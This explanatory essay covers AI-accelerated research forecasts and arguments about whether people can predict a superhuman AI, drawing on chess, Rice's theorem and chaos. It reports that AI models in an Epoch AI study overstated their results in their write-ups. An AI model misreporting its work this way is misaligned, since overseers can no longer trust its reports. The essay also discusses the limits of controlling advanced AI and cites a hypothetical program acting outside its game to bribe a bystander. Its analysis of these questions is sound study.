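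1. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, because AI may not have caused all of the speedup.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about 4 to 9.
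3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

The second step matters most. If labour counted for 30% of the result and experiments for 70%, labour would have to speed up by a factor of 10 to 39 even before the third step. So the match between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weaker confirmation than it looks.

People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group (METR, 2026). They may have been thinking of METR's early 2025 study, in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points.

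In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure in several standard economic models, and every one implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

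Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier described even a fourfold speedup as very unlikely, defining it as AI helping as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast. Cotra's estimate uses the same demanding definition and is more than twice that speedup.

### The share of research that AI does by itself

Anthropic estimated that AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% in March. It sorted the work by how closely people supervised it, which is a reasonable way to track automation but does not measure how valuable the work is. If an AI system fixes a thousand small bugs unsupervised while a person spends the same week deciding what the next model should be, AI's share of the work depends on how one weighs the two tasks.

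Even taken at face value, 26% is too small to explain a large speedup. If that 26% of the work now took people no time and they did the rest at their old pace, they would finish everything 1.35 times as fast. To reach Cotra's tenfold gain, they would also have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast, so most of the gain would have to come from work that people and AI do together. That agrees with METR's account of October, in which AI was mainly helping people with research, with early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training.

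The two percentages also show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve:

- On a straight line, the share rises by 5 points a month and reaches 100% around November 2027.
- On an S-shaped curve, with the odds rising by the same factor each month, it passes 90% around the beginning of January 2027.
- On an exponential curve, it would have reached 100% in October 2026, which METR's account rules out.

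*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This forecast is close to a straight-line extrapolation. Such extrapolations tend to be too optimistic near the end of a process like this, because people usually hand over last the tasks that AI does worst.

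### Where AI researchers still fail

Two studies from the same months reported much less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models came closer but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

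Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

One training method and two research questions are a small sample, and other choices might have given better results. But the failures were similar. The agents could carry out research but could not reliably produce research that experts considered good.

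Agents can fail in this way while the company that uses them doubles its pace. A researcher might have ten ideas a week and time to test two. An assistant with no research judgement but great skill at programming could let her test all ten. She would learn much more each week, even though the assistant would achieve nothing if it had to choose the ideas itself. At Anthropic, people still supply most of the direction, and METR's measurement covers what people and AI achieve together. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues measured something closer to what AI achieves without that direction.

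The studies also measured different kinds of success. METR's benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable results, which are the easiest to train AI on. It is much harder to check whether a paper answers an open question well. Anthropic's staff may also have used stronger models, since they work with unreleased ones.

If the AI lacks human judgement, as this explanation suggests, the speedup should flatten once the researcher in the example can test every idea she has. It would rise again, perhaps sharply, once AI could supply good ideas of its own. We cannot tell from the doubled pace or the two failures when that will happen. The overstated write-ups also take up time, because people have to check reports they cannot trust.

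### Tests that are wearing out

Better data would help, but Kinniment and colleagues warned in METR's November 2026 capability update that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports. On the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. The same test could not detect another improvement of that size, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. A test stops being informative when a system can do nearly all of it. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic acknowledged by August that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", and it became less confident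 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

METR used to run controlled trials comparing how long software developers took on tasks with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers were withholding some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial is likely to underestimate how much time it saves. Heavy users of AI may not take part at all.

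Staff surveys are no substitute for measurement. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR accepted the report's conclusion about risk, but based on other evidence.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the time-horizon graph relies on unrealistic tasks and on human times from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time is robust, which answers part of this criticism but not the objection that the tasks are unrealistic.

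Saturated tests and missing volunteers hide progress, while enthusiastic self-reports and training aimed at benchmarks exaggerate it, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known recent forecast of a takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and others in 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Much earlier writing on the subject was too vague to grade, but *AI 2027* includes many predictions with numbers and dates, and its authors have kept checking them.

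Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that the quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. The February estimate also depended on how they averaged the predictions. They preferred to group them by category, but taking each prediction separately gave a median of 84%.

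They also changed their forecasting model. The earlier version estimated when AI would reach the time horizon needed to replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described "huge weaknesses" in this method: nobody knows what that time horizon is, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend is faster than exponential. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speedup, because a speedup of 1 means no help, and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. Rises from 1.5 to 2 and from 2 to 3 therefore each count as one doubling. The new method made them somewhat more confident but moved their dates only slightly.

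METR's assessment changed their forecasts much more. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They define this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the milestone would probably be reached in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

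They calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 2 to the power 0.8. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. The scenario was too optimistic in February and too cautious in November because the two comparisons were of different things. AI's abilities had grown more slowly than the scenario assumed, but a given level of ability seems to have sped up research more than it assumed.

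The revision depends heavily on the estimate for Anthropic alone. If the multiple of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate, and AI again caused 80% of it, then AI's own contribution is only about 1.3. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling, though they thought such errors very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### Who was surprised

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra thinks the result points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. An earlier post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. By Cotra's reasoning,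 speedups of that size would have had little effect on overall progress.

Mowshowitz was not surprised, mainly because the companies had been saying much the same thing. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders had reasons to discount such statements, since a company preparing to sell shares benefits from sounding impressive. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 also still looks too bold, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. The company's estimate of its present speed may have been right even if its forecast of what it will achieve by a given date is wrong.

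The longer record of forecasts is poor, and the errors go both ways, so forecasters cannot correct for them by simply adding or subtracting a few years. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence is 25 years wide and still open. The 2027 scenario overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, and many of the forecasters who expected little acceleration in 2026 underestimated it.

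### What AI researchers expect

Most of these forecasters belong to a fairly small community that studies takeoff professionally. Surveys reach a wider group, but their results quickly go out of date. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey in late 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Respondents to a survey one year earlier had put the date at 2060.

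The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task better than people would need another 69 years to do every job. The researchers they surveyed probably had no settled forecast and made one up when asked.

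Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting researchers to developing AI autonomously, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe their work will change the world.

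METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, started from the expectation that AI agents might match human researchers on difficult months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to surpass every human researcher within about a year.

### Has the disagreement narrowed?

Most of the people who study AI research closely now think that AI is speeding it up by a meaningful amount, which was still disputed at the beginning of 2026. They disagree about how much, and METR's own range for the speedup is wide, from 1.3 to 3. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do the research without people have also moved closer together, to around 2027 and 2028. In May, before METR's assessment, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%.

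This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters had reached it separately. They revised their dates within days of one another after reading the same document, which lacked most of its key evidence. If METR's judgement is wrong, their forecasts are probably all wrong too.

Researchers agree much less about what full automation would lead to. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow. Davidson, who helped develop the multi-sector growth model, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

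METR's result mostly concerns the first stage, which now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. It is also some evidence about the second stage, because a doubling of progress through extra labour rules out the most pessimistic views of the shortage of computing power for experiments. That shortage could still become serious later. Davidson's view of the third stage changed only slightly.

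*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the search was. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing throughout the year METR studied, so the results don't show whether the loop would keep accelerating if computing power stayed fixed, which is Davidson's question. No company has yet run that experiment.

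## Whether a weaker mind can predict a stronger one

Knowing exactly how fast AI would improve would not be enough to predict what the improved systems would do. According to premise 4, nobody could predict this, because a less capable mind cannot predict what a more capable one will do. This idea began as a problem in writing fiction.

Vinge never wrote what he considered the important sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried to write a similar story, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. *Vinge's Law*, a page on the AI safety reference site Arbital, gives Yudkowsky's version, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.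 An author would have to be as clever as a much cleverer character to know how that character would think.

Authors can make a character seem somewhat smarter than themselves because they control the story and have plenty of time to write it. A crime writer can plant a clue in chapter two that her detective will need in chapter twenty, give him only cases he can solve, and make a plan work even if it only sounds good. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, though Niven still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write. People trying to predict a real superintelligence could also take extra time, but they would not choose the problems it faced or decide which of its plans succeeded.

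### The chess argument

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to machines. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so by building it they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves.

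The principle applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe, and only to what people can predict "without machine aid".

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this reasoning into a proof by contradiction. The proof in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) is one short paragraph, with these steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
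2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can do that is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability narrowly, as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even if we know its ultimate goals. He accepts that people may still predict better than chance. He also cites Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, but those results apply to programs whether or not they are intelligent. A year later, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy used the same proof in arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

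The supposition in step 1 must be that the person predicts every decision, because someone who predicts only most of them could not make all the same decisions. Refuting this supposition therefore shows only that the person will get at least one decision wrong. A forecaster who was right 999 times out of 1,000 would not contradict the proof.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a chess program trained to predict the moves of amateurs on the website Lichess. In positions from human games, a version trained on good amateurs, rated about 1900, picked the same move as the strongest tested version of Leela, a superhuman chess engine, 63% of the time. If each move were independent, the chance of matching Leela for 40 moves in a row would be about one in a hundred million. Maia would therefore almost certainly fail Yampolskiy's test, despite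 being right about most of Leela's moves.

But the moves a weaker player fails to predict probably matter more than the ones they predict correctly. If a grandmaster and a beginner would both recapture the same pawn, that move doesn't explain why the grandmaster wins. A stronger player's advantage comes from moves the weaker player would not have made, which are also the hardest for the weaker player to predict.

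Step 2 works for chess, because a player who knows which move to make needs no further skill to make it. In other domains, a prediction can be accurate but not detailed enough to let the predictor do the same thing. A concertgoer with a programme knows which sonata the pianist will play next, but she can't play it herself. Yampolskiy could answer that a precise prediction would specify every keystroke, but then the proof would cover only very detailed predictions.

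Step 3 is the weakest, because a person can predict or copy the decisions of a smarter mind without being as smart. A student who has stolen the answer key can predict every answer the professor will give, and a cheat with a chess engine on his phone can play better than the world champion.

Someone who has a copy of a program can predict its decisions by running the copy first. A reader commenting on Arbital's page pointed out that people could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that it searched 100 to 200 million positions a second. If it spent three minutes on a move, a second Deep Blue could predict that move in three minutes, but a person checking one position a second without sleep would need between 570 and 1,140 years.

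Running a copy of a system to predict what it will do requires giving the copy the same inputs as the original. This is easy in chess but hard for a system that reads the news and answers email. If the original is a dangerous superintelligence, the copy is dangerous too.

Forecasters can also learn from past behaviour without reproducing the reasoning behind it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results are good evidence that predicting moves and playing well are separate skills. The strong chess engines Leela and Stockfish matched amateurs' moves at most 46% of the time, while Maia's best result was almost 53%. For players rated 1100 to 1900, every version of Maia, even the one trained only on the weakest of those players, predicted moves better than every version of the engines. Letting Maia search ahead, which is essential to strong play, made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less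 accurate.

Predicting a system from its past behaviour may work badly for a self-improving AI. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million human chess games, and human players do not redesign their own brains between games. If an AI keeps changing itself, the record of its behaviour goes out of date. Its most important decisions may also be of a kind it has never faced.

The definition in step 4 also leaves gaps. A superintelligence could be smarter than any person overall without being unpredictable at everything. Anyone can predict its answer to 7 × 8 if its goal is to answer correctly. It could also be smarter than any one person without being smarter than a hundred specialists who have a month, and AI tools of their own, to study a decision it made in a second.

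Where nobody knows perfect play, a weaker player still can't foresee every move of a stronger one by unaided thought, at least in the time the stronger one takes. This is close to true by definition, but it means that people who build a system to make better decisions than theirs can't also expect to work out each decision themselves beforehand, so they need some other reason to trust it. Premise 4 makes the much stronger claim that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one at all, which neither the chess argument nor Yampolskiy's proof supports.

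### Skilled surprises and coin tosses

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that the "creative unpredictability of intelligence" is unlike the noise of a random number generator. On this view, being unable to guess a chess player's next move is different from being unable to guess how a coin will land. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the difference with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. In each position, a player writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random using her probabilities.

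Suppose she always gives a 70% probability to the move she thinks best and spreads the remaining 30% over moves she thinks are worse. If her probabilities are accurate, Deep Blue and RandomBlue will each depart from her favourite about 12 times in 40 moves. RandomBlue's departures will mostly be mistakes, while Deep Blue's will mostly be better than the move she preferred. She should therefore expect to beat RandomBlue easily and lose to Deep Blue, even though she assigns the same probabilities to both opponents' moves.

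An unlikely move from Deep Blue is therefore bad news for the human player, because Deep Blue plays the move that it calculates has the best chance of winning. If that move looked poor to her, she has probably missed something. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is good news, because it has no hidden merit except by luck. Five heads in a row from a coin are similarly surprising but don't help predict the sixth toss.

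A weaker chess player can expect to lose without being able to say which moves will beat her, even though the moves determine the result. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain that someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing all their consequences. There are far too many possible games for anyone to work through, and even the best chess engines can't do it. A stronger player knows more about those games, and each move that surprises the weaker player is evidence of something she had missed.

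A single surprising move is poor evidence of a program's skill, because observers can confuse a surprise caused by skill with one caused by a bug or a random choice. A long record of results is much better evidence. In the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue made a strange move that, according to the writer Nate Silver, Kasparov took as a sign of superior intelligence. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston says the cause seems to have been a bug. TIME suggests that the computer had too many options and no clear preference, so it chose at random. Move 37 in the match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol was a different kind of surprise. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) says the move completely surprised both Lee and the commentators, and cites it as a prime example of knowledge that only a machine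 had.

Elo ratings summarise such a record. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

With a 400-point advantage, the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 91%. The formula doesn't depend on the individual moves, so a spectator who could not predict any of them could still use it. It also does not determine how the stronger player gets the points, since 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games give the same score as 82 wins and 18 draws.

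Chess ratings depend on many games played under the same rules. Without that record, even experts can be unsure who will win. Campbell knew Deep Blue as well as almost anyone, and was confident that the 1997 version was much better than the one that had lost to Kasparov the year before, but he still thought a draw was the most likely result of the rematch. A new superintelligence acting in the world would have no rating at all, so any confidence about what it would achieve has to come from another source, such as knowledge of its aims.

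### Options nobody thought of

Unlike a chess player, who can list her opponent's legal moves, people cannot list everything an AI system might do in the world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the term for situations where people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind, so the agent can do things they never considered.

In the weak form, people fail to think of a strategy but could see why it works once shown it. In the strong form, the strategy depends on facts they don't know, so they wouldn't recognise it as a solution even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. He might not think of running cold river water over the walls, but he would understand the idea. He would not understand how the machine in a sketch of an air conditioner could cool the house unless someone explained it or switched the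 machine on.

How much an agent can surprise people depends on the domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if more computing power keeps leading to better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because people can explore it completely. Guessing a long random password isn't rich either, because there is no partial progress to make, and a brilliant guesser may do no better than a stupid one. Human psychology is rich. Rich domains are also more likely to have rules that people haven't discovered, and these unknown rules make the strong form possible.

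The rules of even a simple game limit an agent only if the agent can't act outside the game. In a far-fetched example from Arbital, a tic-tac-toe program turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

Chess permits only the weak form, because players know all the rules and can check any line of play that someone shows them. Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn what a superhuman player knows. They searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that appeared in its games but not in human ones. They turned these ideas into puzzles for four grandmasters. The grandmasters tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

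At first, each grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in 0% to 38% of the puzzles. After studying the solutions, they each found it in 42% to 58%. Together they improved from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The sample is small, one grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Still, the grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood a good deal. In one line, AlphaZero prepared to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which breaks a basic principle of chess. The grandmaster had missed the quiet bishop move that made this possible, but called it clever after seeing the analysis. In the second test, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but didn't trust it and chose a different one.

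The 11th-century builder in the air conditioner example lacked the relevant physics, but he had much the same kind of brain as a modern builder and could have learned it in a few years. His ignorance was therefore less serious than the dog's ignorance of what the vet is doing, though the two may seem similar. The example shows that people are hard to predict when they know important facts that the forecaster doesn't, even if they are no more intelligent.

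Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides of whether people can set limits on what a more intelligent agent could do. One argument is that people in the 10th century could not have set limits on 20th-century technology, although they were equally human, and that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the real laws of the universe. The opposing argument is that people understand some domains well enough to rule things out. For example, no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. These arguments are compatible because they suit different domains. Chemists can be fairly confident about what a superintelligence could not do with a flask of acid, but nobody can be as confident about what it could not persuade people to do.

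### Systems no smarter than their makers

The chess argument requires the system to be more capable than whoever is trying to predict it. To predict all of a human-equivalent system's decisions, someone would only have to be as capable as it is, and by assumption some people are. Premise 4 therefore applies only once the system or its successors have improved beyond the people trying to predict them.

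Uneven abilities complicate this, because by the time a system matches people at its weakest skills, it will already be far ahead of them at others. The chess argument would apply to its mathematics, for example, long before it applied to its judgement of character.

Equal ability does not make two minds predictable to each other. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's comparison, the strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish chose the same move in only 47% of positions, although both played far better than the amateurs whose games supplied the positions. Leela agreed more often, 63% of the time, with the much weaker Maia. Similar methods seem to have mattered more than similar strength, since Maia and Leela have similar neural networks, whereas the Stockfish of the time relied on fast search and rules written by human experts. Some of the disagreements mean little, because a position can have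 several equally good moves, but the figures still fit badly with Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence.

A human-equivalent AI might be hard to predict because it searches for solutions in an unfamiliar way. Campbell contrasted the human approach to chess, based on patterns and intuition, with the machine's search through millions or billions of possibilities. An AI can surprise people even if it is less competent than they are overall, because it considers options they don't. Arbital suggests that this can explain most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. Such a system's mistakes may be equally unfamiliar, and predicting its exact decisions requires predicting those mistakes too.

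A system is unlikely to be completely alien to us. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it learned without human games. Apparently some concepts are useful to any strong chess player. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they presumably share many more of our concepts, though they may not use them as we do.

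If a developer ran millions of copies of the system, nobody could keep track of everything they were doing, even if each copy behaved like a typical researcher. People already have this problem with large organisations, and better monitoring could reduce it.

Once improvement begins, the AI has the same trouble predicting its successor that its makers had predicting it. Vinge's principle implies that an AI designing a successor better than itself must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) describes a related formal problem. If a truthful AI creates another AI, and knows both the new system's code and that it is truthful, then the new system is less intelligent than its creator in a certain formal sense. To create a truthful successor that is more intelligent in that sense, an AI must therefore lack at least one of those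 two pieces of knowledge. After a few rounds of improvement, people could be relying on an AI they can't predict to approve a successor that it can't predict.

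## Formal limits on predicting a program or its successors

An AI system is a program, and some limits on predicting programs apply to every forecaster, however intelligent. People who think advanced AI is unpredictable in principle often cite these limits. If they are right, premise 4 does not depend on the chess argument.

### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. An algorithm decides a property if it finishes with the right yes-or-no answer for every program.

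The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code. The program would then run for ever if the prediction was "stops", and stop if the prediction was "runs for ever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

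Rice's theorem follows because a checker for any other semantic property could be turned into a checker for stopping. Take the property of squaring a number:

1. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any program squares its input.
2. Take any program P and any input i. Write a new program that first runs P on i, ignores the result, and then returns the square of whatever number the user typed.
3. If P stops on i, the new program squares its input. If P never stops, the new program never returns anything.
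4. The squaring checker would therefore reveal whether P stops on i, which no algorithm can do for every P and i.

The same construction works for properties that matter more. Suppose a program runs P sealed off from the rest of the computer and then, in place of the squaring step, deletes all of a company's files. It deletes the files exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program would delete them could also tell whether P stops. So no checker can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones.

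The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with 300 bits of memory and no outside input has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so after that many steps it must have stopped or started repeating itself. In principle, someone could find out which by watching it run for that long. But 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so this is of little help in practice.

### Computational irreducibility

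If a program has a time limit, anyone can find out what it does by running it until the time is up. A forecaster needs the answer sooner, and can often use a shortcut. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion takes a billion steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three steps.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find a system's state after n steps is to work through all n steps. He studied cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a fixed rule updates all the cells at once, based on the values of each cell and its neighbours.

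This definition is hard to make precise. Zwirn and Delahaye point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) that someone could work through a slightly different series of states and convert the last one into the right answer, which would technically avoid the automaton's own path but save no time. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) uses a looser definition, on which every method of computing the result must go through a close approximation of the step-by-step calculation, so no method can be faster than an efficient step-by-step one. It is much harder to show that a particular system meets the definition, and most examples are only candidates.

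It can be proved that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a predictor could take any program with a limit of a million steps and work out its yes-or-no answer in a thousand. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and gives the opposite answer. This program would finish in a little over a thousand steps, well within its limit, and the prediction would be wrong. The argument doesn't rule out a predictor that needs the full million steps, because the program would run out of time before it could contradict the prediction.

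The exact version of this result is the time hierarchy theorem. It implies, for example, that some problems with an input of length n are solvable in about n² log² n steps but not in about n². Zwirn and Delahaye use it to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine, which runs any program it receives, by more than a factor of about log² n, which is roughly 400 for an input a million symbols long.

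These results ignore constant factors, so a computer a thousand times as fast can still predict a slower one by running the same program ahead of it. They also concern methods that work for infinitely many inputs. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for any single calculation, the fastest program just prints the answer.

### Chaos

The shortcut results apply even to a forecaster who knows a system's exact state. In a chaotic system, by contrast, a forecaster who knows the rules perfectly still fails because small errors in measuring its current state grow exponentially.

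If an error starts at size e and doubles every period, it reaches e × 2ⁿ after n periods. A forecast that can tolerate an error of size L is therefore useful for log₂(L/e) periods:

| Initial error, as a share of the largest tolerable error | Useful length of the forecast |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10.0 periods |
| One millionth | 19.9 periods |
| One billionth | 29.9 periods |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends a forecast by only about ten doubling periods, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days. Doubling periods can be extremely short. According to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

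Chaos makes forecasts sensitive to small errors in the starting point, whereas in growth curves an error in the exponent matters far more. Chaos affects an AI system mainly through its surroundings. A digital program run twice from the same state, with the same inputs and random numbers, does the same thing both times. But a system that reads the news and trades shares has inputs that nobody can forecast far ahead, so nobody can forecast its exact actions far ahead either.

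A superintelligence would have the same difficulty, since sensors a thousand times as good as ours would extend its forecasts by only ten periods. But it might not need long forecasts if it could keep correcting its course, just as a child can balance a broom on her hand without knowing which way it will tip ten seconds later.

### Rational agents who learn about each other

People and AI agents, unlike the weather, may change their plans when they expect others to predict them. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young proved that perfectly rational players of some games cannot learn to predict each other.

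Their example is a version of matching pennies. Every day Ann and Bob each turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, Bob buys Ann a treat, and if they differ, Ann buys Bob one. The treat is ice cream, a milkshake, Coke or crisps, depending on which sides the pennies show, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one.

Suppose Bob has been alternating and played heads yesterday. Ann predicts tails, so she plays tails for certain. But if Bob is also a good predictor, he expects this and plays heads, which makes Ann's prediction wrong. The same thing happens whenever both players are certain what to do.

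Ann and Bob could both predict well only if at least one of them chose at random, since the other could then learn the odds. But a rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to that player. If Bob thinks Ann has a 12.7% chance of playing heads, his liking for the treats would have to make his two options exactly equal in value at that probability. When tastes can take any value within a range, the probability of such an exact balance is zero, so at least one player must be predicting badly.

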